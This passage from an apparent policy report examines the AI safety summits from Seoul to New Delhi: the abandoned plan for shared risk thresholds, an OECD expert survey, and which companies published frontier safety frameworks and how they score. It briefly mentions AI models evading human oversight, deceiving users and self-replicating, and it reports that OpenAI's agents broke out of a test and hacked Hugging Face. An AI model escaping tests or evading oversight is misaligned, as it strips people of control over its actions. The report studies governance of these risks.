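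Rivalry may have added to the caution. Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to sign at Seoul, and in January 2025 Dennis and colleagues were still hoping that Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance would join. A strict common threshold would have held back the signatories but not these competitors. But a company that mainly feared its rivals among the other 15 signatories should have welcomed a common threshold, because everyone would have had to stop at the same point. The signatories gave up that protection by letting each company choose its own threshold, which suggests that they valued their freedom more or could not agree on a common threshold.

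Other evidence suggests that the companies did not want governments to stay away. The heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Sunak in May 2023 and argued that the UK could lead an international summit on governing AI. Anthropic gave the British institute access to its models for testing, and its co-founder Jack Clark praised the institute for working as quickly as a start-up, in remarks that Ritchie and colleagues quote. The companies also promised to withhold a model in the extreme case, which could cost them a great deal. But a company that gives testers access voluntarily can also withdraw it. When MPs asked Clifford about the testing agreement, he said that it was not a law and that in theory the parties could "walk away from it tomorrow".

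Governments had their own reasons to leave companies flexibility. The British government warned in 2023 that regulating these models early could stifle innovation. When the Labour government that took office in July 2024 did not immediately introduce the binding rules it had promised, Ritchie and colleagues suggested that it might have feared losing investment from American companies. That decision came after the Seoul summit, but the ministers at Seoul faced the same companies.

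None of this shows that a company asked for a particular phrase or removed a stricter one. The evidence is the pattern of the wording and the companies' commercial interests. Those interests are still the best explanation for the missing procedures in the companies' text, because they explain which procedures are missing.

### Nobody had the job of carrying the work forward

The summit series has no permanent secretariat, the small office that usually keeps an international process going between meetings. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, January 2025) described a series that governments had organised without formal structures. The paper drew on a workshop with representatives of the earlier summits' organisers, and its authors include two researchers at Google DeepMind. It suggested that a secretariat could track commitments and follow them up between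 summits.

The people who knew the Bletchley agreements best left almost immediately. Clifford appeared before MPs on a Wednesday and finished his job that Friday. Jonathan Black, the prime minister's other representative, was on leave from the civil service and expected to return to a fellowship at Oxford. When an MP asked whether someone should do the work permanently, the senior official Emran Mian replied that the department had not yet made decisions about leadership. The same MP had earlier asked whether the next two summits would concentrate on safety. Clifford said that South Korea and France had agreed to host on that basis, but that the choice was theirs. France later changed the agenda.

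The scientific report had a chair and staff, but the ministers at Seoul gave the threshold proposals only a deadline. Nobody had announced a host to follow France, so if the proposals were late, there might not be another summit to receive them.

The lack of a secretariat better explains what happened to postponed items than why they were postponed. Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit, so its officials could draw on their knowledge of Bletchley, yet the ministers still left the thresholds for later. The companies didn't need an international office to decide when they would report. Governments had also chosen to do without one. A permanent office would have meant giving up some control, and Velasco, Martinet and colleagues believed that the loose arrangement had made it easier to win governments over, since each host could shape its own summit. In a follow-up of the same name, Velasco, Schuler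 and colleagues (July 2026) found that the series still relied on informal governance, agendas set by the host and an ad hoc secretariat.

### Signatures first, detail later

The organisers of Bletchley mainly wanted to start a process. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that in the summer of 2023 the organisers would probably have been happy just to put AI safety on the international agenda. He counted the next two summits among Bletchley's four main achievements because governments could use them to check whether they were living up to the declaration. Donelan similarly said at the end of the Seoul summit that the agreements marked the beginning of "Phase Two", according to the UK government. When Bhatti told the Commons that the government was "only just getting started", Bryant asked what had taken it so long.

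A serious argument for collecting signatures first is that a precise limit binds only the developers who accept it, and those who most need a limit may be the most likely to refuse. If the Seoul text had set one strict threshold for everybody, perhaps only the three companies with existing frameworks would have signed. They would have promised roughly what they were already doing, and the other 13 would have promised nothing. Under the general text, all 16 committed to writing a framework, including a Chinese company and two from the United Arab Emirates.

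The argument is stronger still for governments. Dennis and colleagues pointed out that the summit series was the only international forum on AI, apart from the UN, in which China regarded itself as a founding member, and they thought the UN poorly suited to detailed technical agreements between major powers. If a text had driven China away, the series would have lost something no other forum could replace. They also argued that the series had saved years compared with building an institution in the traditional way. By January 2025, with a new American administration about to take office, they thought securing the existing promises might matter more than strengthening them, and that "demanding too much too quickly" could drive participants away.

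Defenders can also point to results. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues credit the regular meetings with turning the first discussions into firmer commitments, since companies at Seoul promised frameworks that they would present in Paris. They also say the summits strengthened the position of safety staff inside AI companies and gave the drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI something to build on. Premature rules can also do harm. Even the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that wanted faster action, accepted that the government had reason to worry about committing itself to rules that would soon be outdated, but it added that moving too slowly would leave existing risks unaddressed while new ones emerged.

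Defenders assume that general wording attracts signatures. It did at Bletchley, but China stayed out of the Seoul Ministerial Statement even though ministers had promised very little in it. Defenders also assume that the people at later meetings will want to add the detail. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who attended the Paris summit, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025) that he and many others had underestimated how quickly political priorities would change. Organisers who leave details for later rely on hosts and governments that may not yet be in office.

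The defenders' argument is also much stronger for thresholds than for procedures. A government might refuse to sign a text that would stop its leading company from releasing a model. It seems less likely to refuse because the text named three institutes to draft proposals by December, or asked companies to report once a year. If somebody did suggest such a clause at Seoul and a government or company threatened to leave over it, then the organisers gave up the procedure to keep the signature, and the defenders' argument covers that too. If nobody suggested one, the organisers could have had both the procedure and the signature.

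## What became of the governments' plan for shared risk thresholds?

Governments still have no shared threshold for severe AI risk. The ministers at Seoul hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit in February 2025, but they published none, and no summit since then has taken up the plan. The EU's computing-power threshold is the closest to an intergovernmental one, but it applies only under EU law and is used to identify models that need closer attention, not models too dangerous to release.

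Some people worked on the question of shared thresholds in the nine months between the Seoul and Paris summits, but they got only as far as finding out what experts thought a good threshold would look like.

### What experts told the OECD

The ministers had put nobody in charge of drafting, but on 26 July 2024, two months after Seoul, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) opened a public consultation. The OECD is a group of mostly wealthy countries that compares policies and advises on them. Its launch notice, *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems*, listed Seoul first among recent developments. The notice also said that 27 countries and 16 companies had "committed to setting risk thresholds", the same mistake British ministers and journalists had made.

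The OECD promised only that the answers would inform further research and analysis for policymakers. It did not offer to write the ministers' proposals, and it would have been an awkward choice because ten of the 27 countries, including India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, were not members.

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) report the results of the consultation and of a separate expert survey, which ran from mid-September to mid-October 2024. They invited 379 people to take the survey, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. About two-thirds of those who gave their country lived in the United States, the United Kingdom, France or Canada. Respondents rated their agreement with 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

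| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can affect how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
| Government authorities should be able to enforce thresholds | 1.46 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and others should set them | 1.08 |
| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Governments and companies should set them between them | −0.03 |
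| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set them for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set them | −1.43 |

Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold, which the companies at Seoul had not promised. They most firmly rejected thresholds that companies set alone. But while governments have no thresholds of their own, companies do set them alone, except where a law adds requirements.

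The experts were lukewarm about having governments set the outer limits and each company set its own thresholds within them, which is roughly how the two Seoul plans would have fitted together if both had succeeded. The average of −0.03 doesn't show that they opposed the idea, because an average near zero can reflect either indifference or sharp disagreement.

Experts disagreed, or had no firm view, on three questions that anyone drafting a proposal would have to answer. One was how to justify a particular threshold. Experts surveyed mildly favored three methods, which were asking experts, borrowing the limits that other dangerous industries use, and weighing costs against benefits. All three scored between 0.59 and 0.63, which gave ministers little basis for choosing among them. A fourth method, which looks at the risks people already accept in everyday activities such as driving, scored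 −0.02.

Another question was how many thresholds there should be. Respondents wanted two lines, one above which a risk is unacceptable (1.25) and a lower one below which a risk is broadly acceptable and needs no further safeguards (0.91). But when the survey asked whether there should be two tiers of risk threshold, the average was 0.02. Some respondents may have wanted more than two tiers, though that option scored only 0.50 and a quarter of the answers to it were neutral.

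The last question was what a company should do when a model crosses a threshold. Schuett and colleagues write that experts agreed on little beyond reporting the breach, but the individual scores show broader agreement. The survey defined a *red line* as a capability that would be unacceptable whatever safeguards a company added. If a model crossed one, respondents thought the company should tell an independent public body (1.35) and pause development and deployment (1.27). They also favoured a pause, less strongly, if a model passed a capability threshold and the company lacked adequate safeguards (0.83). There was no such agreement on a strict rule against releasing a model above a risk threshold, which scored 0.00, mainly because respondents didn't trust the methods for estimating risk.

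The ministers at Seoul had started from two kinds of capability, help with chemical or biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight. The survey gave reasonable support for a modest draft that would have listed a few such capabilities, let accredited outsiders check for them and required a pause if a model had one. Disagreement among experts was a good reason not to set a limit such as "one chance in a million a year", but a weaker reason to propose nothing.

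Companies might have resisted even the modest draft. Private-sector respondents were less keen than the others on telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold. Their support averaged 0.50, against 1.33 for the others. They also tended to oppose using computing power to pick out models for closer scrutiny, which the others supported. The 45 participants in the public consultation were divided over computing power too. Most of those who addressed the issue wanted it used only alongside other measures, and one warned that a threshold set too high would become "a decorative measure".

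Schuett and colleagues call their results suggestive rather than authoritative. Their survey had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea, so the results may overstate how popular thresholds are.

The full results came out in August 2025, six months after the Paris summit, but governments could have had the main findings earlier. On 14 November 2024 the researchers presented preliminary results to an OECD expert group, at a meeting open to government delegates. According to the OECD (2024), some participants wanted more thought about when thresholds are useful. They gave speed limits as a case where a threshold may make sense, because the danger rises substantially above a certain value. They also distinguished between how much risk a model poses, which research can help to establish, and how much risk to tolerate, which is a matter of values that more research will not settle.

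Participants at the same meeting also discussed what to work on in 2025. One proposal, which an expert called particularly timely, was to look for red lines that were both technically achievable and politically feasible. This was close to what the ministers had said they wanted, but the participants favoured work on scenarios of how AI might develop instead.

### The Paris panel and aviation's one in a billion

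At Seoul, Donelan had said that the UK would keep leading international talks on thresholds, according to the UK government. The UK's AI Safety Institute and the OECD held a two-hour session on the subject on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. It was an official side event, held at a science conference in Palaiseau, outside Paris. The programme, OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), lists researchers, company staff and officials from technical bodies, including a nuclear safety specialist and a professor of aerospace engineering, but no ministers as speakers.

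The organisers' write-up, the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, begins with a comparison to aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and land safely happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. If 10,000 airliners each flew 3,000 hours a year, they would fly 30 million hours in total, and a type of failure that just met the limit would bring down one plane about every 33 years.

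Testing a plane for a billion hours would take more than 100,000 years, so engineers instead measure how often the parts fail and combine the results. If a plane can land with any one of three hydraulic systems, and each system fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a billion. This calculation only works if the failures are independent, which they aren't if one leaking pipe can disable all three systems.

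A regulator with a number like this could hold every AI developer to the same standard without telling any of them how to build a model. But participants objected that frontier models are new and change constantly, so there are few past accidents to learn from. They also said that the risks these models could pose are hard to estimate because the models are general-purpose. Someone replied that the nuclear industry was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it.

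The reply is stronger against the first objection than the second. Nuclear engineers could start with rough limits and improve them with experience, and AI developers could do the same. But a reactor has one purpose, and its designers can list most of the ways it might go wrong. A chatbot may help one person debug a payroll system and another plan an attack, and its "failure rate" depends partly on how many people want to attack something. AI also has no unit of exposure equivalent to the flight-hour, because an hour of conversation about recipes does not carry the same risk as an hour about viruses.

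A limit for one narrow danger might still be possible. The survey's respondents leaned towards basing AI risk thresholds on other industries' limits (0.61), but they leaned a little further towards the view that such limits might not apply to AI (0.82).

The panel's participants observed that developers often set capability thresholds in the same areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models acting on their own. They also pointed out that governments can test for capabilities themselves. But they warned that a precise-looking number can hide a value judgement about how safe is safe enough. The organisers closed with a list of open questions, including what to do when a model crosses a threshold.

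### Why the Paris summit left thresholds out

The session came too late to change the summit's text. In *Leaked*, the AI news outlet Transformer published a draft of the statement dated 30 January, eight days before the panel met, and noted that the draft did not discuss thresholds or include a plan for developing them later. The final version was identical, according to the outlet's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*.

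The statement from the AI Action Summit (2025) does not contain the words "threshold", "frontier" or "severe". Its signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but they only "note" the voluntary commitments made there. They did not acknowledge that governments had hoped to bring threshold proposals to Paris, and they set no new date. Of the 27 countries that had stated that ambition at Seoul, 21 are on the published list of signatories. These include France and India, which co-chaired the Paris summit, so the plan's failure can't be explained by a handover to hosts who had never agreed to it.

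France had changed the agenda long before the OECD had any results. In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that the French government had given frontier risks a lower priority in order to promote its own vision of AI governance. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, President Macron wanted to present AI as an opportunity, and the main themes were investment, culture, the environment and access for poorer countries. The Paris summit had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, compared with 100 people at Bletchley. This made agreement much harder but helped France to attract investors, and it announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments.

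The organisers also doubted that the dangers were real, which gave them little reason to spend the summit deciding how much risk to allow. Anne Bouverot, who led the preparations, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence", as Transformer reported when it published the draft. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet write that banners in the main hall carried a similar slogan, and that the programme gave companies no slot to follow up on the safety frameworks they had promised.

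Transformer concluded that the Paris summit was supposed to build on the promises made at Seoul but had ignored them. That is a fair criticism of the summit's statement, though a little unfair to the people in Palaiseau. Transformer also puts most of the blame on France, but the American position makes it doubtful that France deserves it.

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom signed the Paris statement, and neither gave the missing thresholds as its reason. The UK came closest in a letter to a member of the House of Lords, in which the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) wrote that the UK agreed with much of the text but thought it had too little "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. She added that the UK had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. A plan for thresholds would have supplied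 some of the clarity the UK wanted, but the letter doesn't show that it asked for one.

The American government declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette. CSIS reports that Washington disliked the emphasis on multilateral cooperation and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's transcript. A stronger text on thresholds might have kept British support, but it would probably have put the Americans off even more. Most of the leading developers are American, so an agreement without the United States would have left out the companies that mattered most. Even a host that cared about thresholds would have struggled to get a useful agreement on them in February 2025, but it could have published the proposals for governments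 to return to later.

### New Delhi and the talks since then

The declaration from the New Delhi summit in February 2026 does not mention the plan. The text, as reproduced by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, does not contain the words "threshold", "risk" or "safety", and it doesn't refer to any earlier summit. The summit's stated goal was to turn the discussion towards "demonstrable impact", according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by IAPS, an AI policy think tank. In the declaration's passage on secure and trusted AI, governments recognised voluntary measures by industry and a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone may use. Like the testing guidelines that ministers planned at Seoul, these tools do not define which results are too dangerous.

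The United States endorsed this thin text, though it had not signed the one in Paris. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) interprets the endorsement as a sign that Washington may support voluntary, non-binding cooperation while opposing formal global governance of AI. TRT World's *Nations call for trustworthy, secure AI in New Delhi declaration* (2026) noted that the countries had not made concrete commitments. The wide support is therefore little evidence of whether governments could agree on a threshold.

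AI companies also made new promises in New Delhi, where Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others joined Indian developers such as Sarvam AI in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, the commitments aim to better measure how people use AI in the economy and to improve how developers test models across languages and cultures. Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* reports that India's technology minister linked the first aim to policies on jobs when he announced the commitments.

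The second aim picks up a small point from the AI Seoul Summit statement, in which ministers recognised that safety testing methods should take account of cultural and linguistic diversity. This could improve safety, since a safeguard that works in English may fail in Hindi. But neither aim involves a level of danger at which a company must stop.

Work on limits has continued outside the summits. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) reports that civil society groups are bringing scientists together to agree on red lines, and argues that such smaller gatherings suit a divided world better than one large meeting. A group of Western and Chinese scientists had already proposed five red lines at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, two months before ministers met in Seoul. Schuett and colleagues list the five. For example, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human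 approval, and none should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction.

These two largely overlap with the capabilities the ministers named in May, so the ministers had a starting point. The scientists' list would still have needed work, because "substantially" is no easier to measure than the ministers' "meaningfully".

After the Paris summit, some European officials told CSIS that they were thinking of asking for an end to the summits so that governments could concentrate on the UN and other existing bodies. The Paris signatories had reaffirmed their commitment to start a UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva in July 2026. The General Assembly had set it up to discuss cooperation and compare practices, not to negotiate limits, so it was unlikely to produce a threshold, though it does include countries that were never part of the Seoul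 plan.

The United States and China have meanwhile begun talking directly. In September 2026 the American government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi then discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while according to the Chinese account the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement from the talks included such an agreement.

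A threshold shared by the United States and China would cover most of the world's leading developers, which no summit text could do without them. The two governments also seem to share one of the Seoul ministers' worries, that a model could escape human oversight. But "guardrails" is even vaguer than the Seoul plan, which at least specified two kinds of capability and a date. If Trump and Xi have agreed on anything more precise, neither government has published it.

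The Swiss priorities for the Geneva summit in June 2027 include the safe use of AI, which could cover thresholds but doesn't guarantee that they will be discussed. Campos and Touzet suggested after Paris running future summits on two tracks, one for frontier AI and a larger one for AI's benefits. That would let a smaller group return to the Seoul plan while the host keeps a broad agenda. Any proposals that governments bring to Geneva will be more than two years late.

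## Did the companies publish the frameworks they had promised by Paris?

By the time the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, ten of the 16 companies that had signed at Seoul had published a safety framework or a draft of one. Four more companies signed just before the summit, and two of them have frameworks, which brings the total to 12 out of 20. No later count has raised that figure. Nobody in government had the job of checking, and only non-profits publicly named the companies that had not published one.

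### Who published, and when

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists which signatories have published a framework and which have not. The table gives the date of each company's first version.

| Signatory | First framework | Document |
|---|---|---|
| **Signed in May 2024** | | |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Frontier Model Safety Framework |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy |
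| Cohere | February 2025 | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework |
| G42 | February 2025 | Frontier AI Safety Framework |
| Google | May 2024, before the Seoul summit | Frontier Safety Framework |
| IBM | None | A summary of its existing AI governance |
| Inflection AI | None | None |
| Meta | February 2025 | Frontier AI Framework |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework |
| Mistral AI | None | None |
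| Naver | 2024, after the Seoul summit | AI Safety Framework |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Preparedness Framework |
| Samsung Electronics | None | A framework for on-device AI only |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | None |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final version in August 2025 | Risk Management Framework |
| Zhipu AI, now Z.ai | None | None |
| **Added in February 2025** | | |
| 01.AI | None | None |
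| Magic | July 2024, before it signed | AGI Readiness Policy |
| MiniMax | None | None |
| Nvidia | Early 2025 | Frontier AI Risk Assessment |

The deadline clearly prompted companies to publish. Six of the original signatories released the first version of their frameworks in the month of the summit, after eight months in which only Naver had published anything new.

But not all 12 documents resulted from the promise, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed at Seoul, and so did Magic when it joined. A fairer test is to count only the 13 original signatories that did not yet have a framework. Seven of them delivered one. Some of the seven might have written a framework anyway, since the EU was then drafting a code of practice for the same kind of model.

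xAI was the clearest case of a company that was late. It released a draft in February 2025 and gave itself until 10 May to finish. It missed that date too, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. The final version is dated 20 August in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), more than six months after the Paris summit. Four months later, xAI (2025) issued another framework, this time written to comply with a new Californian law.

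Whether a company published a framework seems to depend partly on where it is based. Nine of the 11 American signatories have one, compared with three of the other nine. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) points out that none of the three Chinese signatories has published one. Neither have Samsung and Mistral. Their home countries, South Korea and France, hosted the Seoul and Paris summits, and neither host could have complained about missing frameworks without embarrassing one of its own leading companies.

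The promise to publish has no exception for companies that fall behind the frontier, though some of these companies could argue that they have nothing to put in a framework because the commitments concern frontier models and theirs are some way behind. Naver and Cohere don't build the most advanced models either, and both published frameworks.

Mistral has offered a different defence. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, gave Mistral an F for safety frameworks in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's reply that the index penalises companies that let others download and alter their models, and that businesses using those models can add whatever safety controls they need. Mistral is arguing about who should be responsible for safeguards,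 but it had already accepted some of that responsibility at Seoul.

The EU's AI Office may by now hold frameworks from Mistral and IBM that the public cannot see. Both companies have signed the EU's code of practice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and signatories must supply a framework to the Office. That would satisfy the code, but the companies at Seoul promised to publish their frameworks.

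### Why the counts differ

Nine days after the deadline, the Midas Project (2025), a small American watchdog, published the first systematic check, the Seoul Commitment Tracker, in which it graded each of the original 16 companies against the text of the promise. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. Ten of the 16, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment.

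That last figure matches the number of original signatories that had published something, also ten, and the two groups overlap because some companies published a document that did not fully meet the commitments. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, gives the tracker's full breakdown, in which six companies had met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short. METR's lists also leave six of the original 16 without a framework, and these may well be the same six that the Midas Project found had fallen short.

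The grades reflect the quality of a framework as well as its existence, so a C doesn't show whether a company met the deadline. The Midas Project found vague thresholds even in OpenAI's and Microsoft's frameworks, but it credited several companies with covering the dangers that worry specialists most, such as biological weapons and models that deceive their users.

Later counts mostly agree on 12, but they are less independent than they look. Zhang and colleagues write that eight of the 20 signatories have failed to honour the commitment, a figure they take from METR. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an update issued that November, counts "at least 12" companies that had "published or announced" a framework. That is a looser test, and the report doesn't give the total number of companies considered. Its count could also include companies that never signed the Seoul commitment,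 such as the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which published a framework with a partner in July 2025.

Four choices account for most of the differences.

- **Drafts.** In February 2025 xAI had a draft and no final version. Anyone counting documents would include it, and anyone counting finished policies would have had to wait until August.
- **Partial documents.** IBM's is called *Trustworthy AI at Scale: IBM's AI Safety and Governance Framework*, as cited in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), so a count based on titles would include it. METR leaves it out because it summarises what IBM already did and is not a framework for managing severe risks.
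- **Older policies.** Four companies, including Magic, met the deadline with frameworks that they had written before they made the promise. They complied, but the promise did not cause them to.
- **Denominators.** The Midas Project graded 16 companies, and METR now tracks 20. Two of the four newcomers have no framework, so adding them lowered the share that had published from 63% to 60%.

The line between a framework and a partial document is a matter of judgement. METR counts Cohere's document as a framework, although it notes that Cohere emphasises risks specific to particular uses. On the summit's opening day, Sara Hooker, then Cohere's vice president of research, told an audience in Paris that its response centred on privacy, security, data and languages, while others were more focused on "maybe more sci fi, long-term risks" (Hersey, 2025, *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring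 confusion, summit hears*). The companies had promised frameworks focused on severe risks, so a strict judge might class Cohere's document as partial, like IBM's.

A stricter count could also require the document to contain capability thresholds. METR found them in nine of the 12, all but Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. That requirement would be harsh, since the companies at Seoul were free to define their thresholds in other ways.

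### Who was supposed to check?

When the companies signed, Sunak said the commitments would ensure they provided "transparency and accountability" on their plans, Computer Weekly reported. But no government or institute took on the task of collecting the frameworks on the day they were due or listing which were missing.

The Paris summit was the natural place to follow up with the companies, but its programme didn't include this. Some companies presented their frameworks anyway. Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing for RUSI, recalls that the participating organisations hurriedly arranged these presentations offsite, in hotels around Paris.

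The frameworks came up in at least one discussion. Hersey reports that Lisa Soder, a researcher at the policy organisation Interface, complained there about companies writing that they "may decide" to share information with governments, and that she wanted the commitments put into law. Just before the summit, the OECD had opened a website where developers answer a fixed set of questions about a separate G7 code of conduct, so that readers can compare the answers, but nobody had designed a common form for the Seoul frameworks.

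The British government was the most likely judge, since it had co-hosted the Seoul summit and kept the official list of signatories. In January 2025 it told Parliament that it still intended to introduce binding requirements for the companies building the most powerful models, and that these would build on the voluntary commitments (UK Parliament, 2025). On 7 February it added the four new names to the list. The ministry did not respond when MLex asked for comment. The UK government's page for the commitments records no other update and has no column showing which companies have published their frameworks.

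Five months after the deadline, an MP asked what the government was doing to make sure all signatories honoured their promises. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the junior minister Feryal Clark replied, "We expect all signatories to the Seoul commitments to stand by their agreements." She added that the AI Security Institute, formerly the safety institute, was in discussions with all the major developers, but she did not mention that any company had missed the deadline.

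MPs also asked about Google, including whether the government thought the company had kept the commitments with its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Clark's reply, *Google* (2025), repeated the same expectation and welcomed Google's latest framework, but did not answer that question.

Private discussions may have achieved more than these answers suggest, and an institute that depends on companies for access to their models has good reason not to criticise them in public. But officials had already done most of the work needed for a public list. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the institute among three organisations that had analysed what the existing frameworks have in common without scoring them. The institute could have added the names of the companies that had no framework.

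South Korea and France seem to have said nothing in public about the missing frameworks, and the Paris statement did not mention them either.

British MPs, who had been asking whether companies kept their promises, have since begun to question whether voluntary commitments are enough. In May 2026 one MP told the minister Kanishka Narayan that relying on them was insufficient. Narayan pointed to existing rules on how people use AI and to new powers over chatbots, according to UK Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked him again that September in the committee's letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

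The promise to publish therefore had a clear standard and public information, two of the four parts of accountability. A company either had a framework by the summit or did not, and anyone could check its website. The promise lacked the other two parts, an official judge and a set consequence. METR, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute judged the companies themselves, but a bad grade from a non-profit is a weak penalty. Mistral did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey.

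### The promises to the White House

An earlier set of promises is much harder to check because the companies didn't specify what they would produce and by when. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights from theft and research AI's risks to society.

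Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to find out whether the 16 companies had kept their word. Because the commitments did not specify how much action was enough, they split the text into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a verbatim excerpt. The promise on research into societal risks, for example, became four questions, including whether the company takes steps to protect children. They then went through hundreds of documents the companies had released by the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence.

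The average score was 53%. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero in this study means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, not that the company had broken it. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company with excellent security may prefer not to describe it. Apple also had less than six months to act on its promises. The study is therefore better evidence of how little outsiders could verify than of how the companies behaved. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, because nobody had set up a way to monitor them. They recommend that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show completion, fit the kind of company that signs, and require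 a public report, perhaps after six months.

The promise to publish a framework came close to meeting the first and last of those recommendations. Checking whether a company kept it takes an afternoon. People disagree about whether borderline documents like IBM's count, but nobody disputes that Inflection has published nothing. The 53% and the 60% are not comparable, because the first measures many kinds of conduct and the second measures whether a document exists.

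But the same companies tend to do well on both sets of commitments. Ten companies signed both, and eight of them have published a framework, compared with four of the ten that signed only at Seoul. The study's top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time, and all six have published frameworks. Size, money and an existing safety team probably explain part of the record, regardless of how the promises were worded.

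The wording still seems to have mattered. Of the terms left open at Seoul, only the company frameworks specified what was due, when and from whom, and more than half of the companies published one. The governments' threshold proposals were due on the same date, but nobody was assigned to write them, and none appeared. The frameworks were also much easier to deliver, because no company needed anyone else's agreement.

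## Do the frameworks say enough to hold a company to them?

The frameworks mostly don't say enough to hold a company to them. At Seoul, the companies promised that their frameworks would supply terms the agreement had left open, including where the thresholds lie and what happens when a model reaches one. The 12 companies that published a framework filled in some of these terms but often postponed the rest again, especially for the most dangerous models. Several companies have since loosened terms they had already set.

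### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The most detailed assessment comes from SaferAI, a research group that rates how AI companies manage risk. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries with a longer history of managing danger, such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four subjects: identifying risks, measuring them and deciding how much to accept, reducing them, and governance, meaning who in the company decides and who checks. Each subject counts for a quarter of the total score.

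A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 50% for a moderate treatment with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

| Company | Overall | Measuring and accepting risk | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 15% |
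| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 11% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | 7% |
| *Median* | 18% | 17% | 20% |
| *Best score on every criterion, combined* | 54% | 39% | 75% |

For the last row, Stelling and colleagues imagined a framework that matched the best score any company had achieved on each criterion. It would score 54%, so a typical company could triple its score by copying promises that its competitors have already published.

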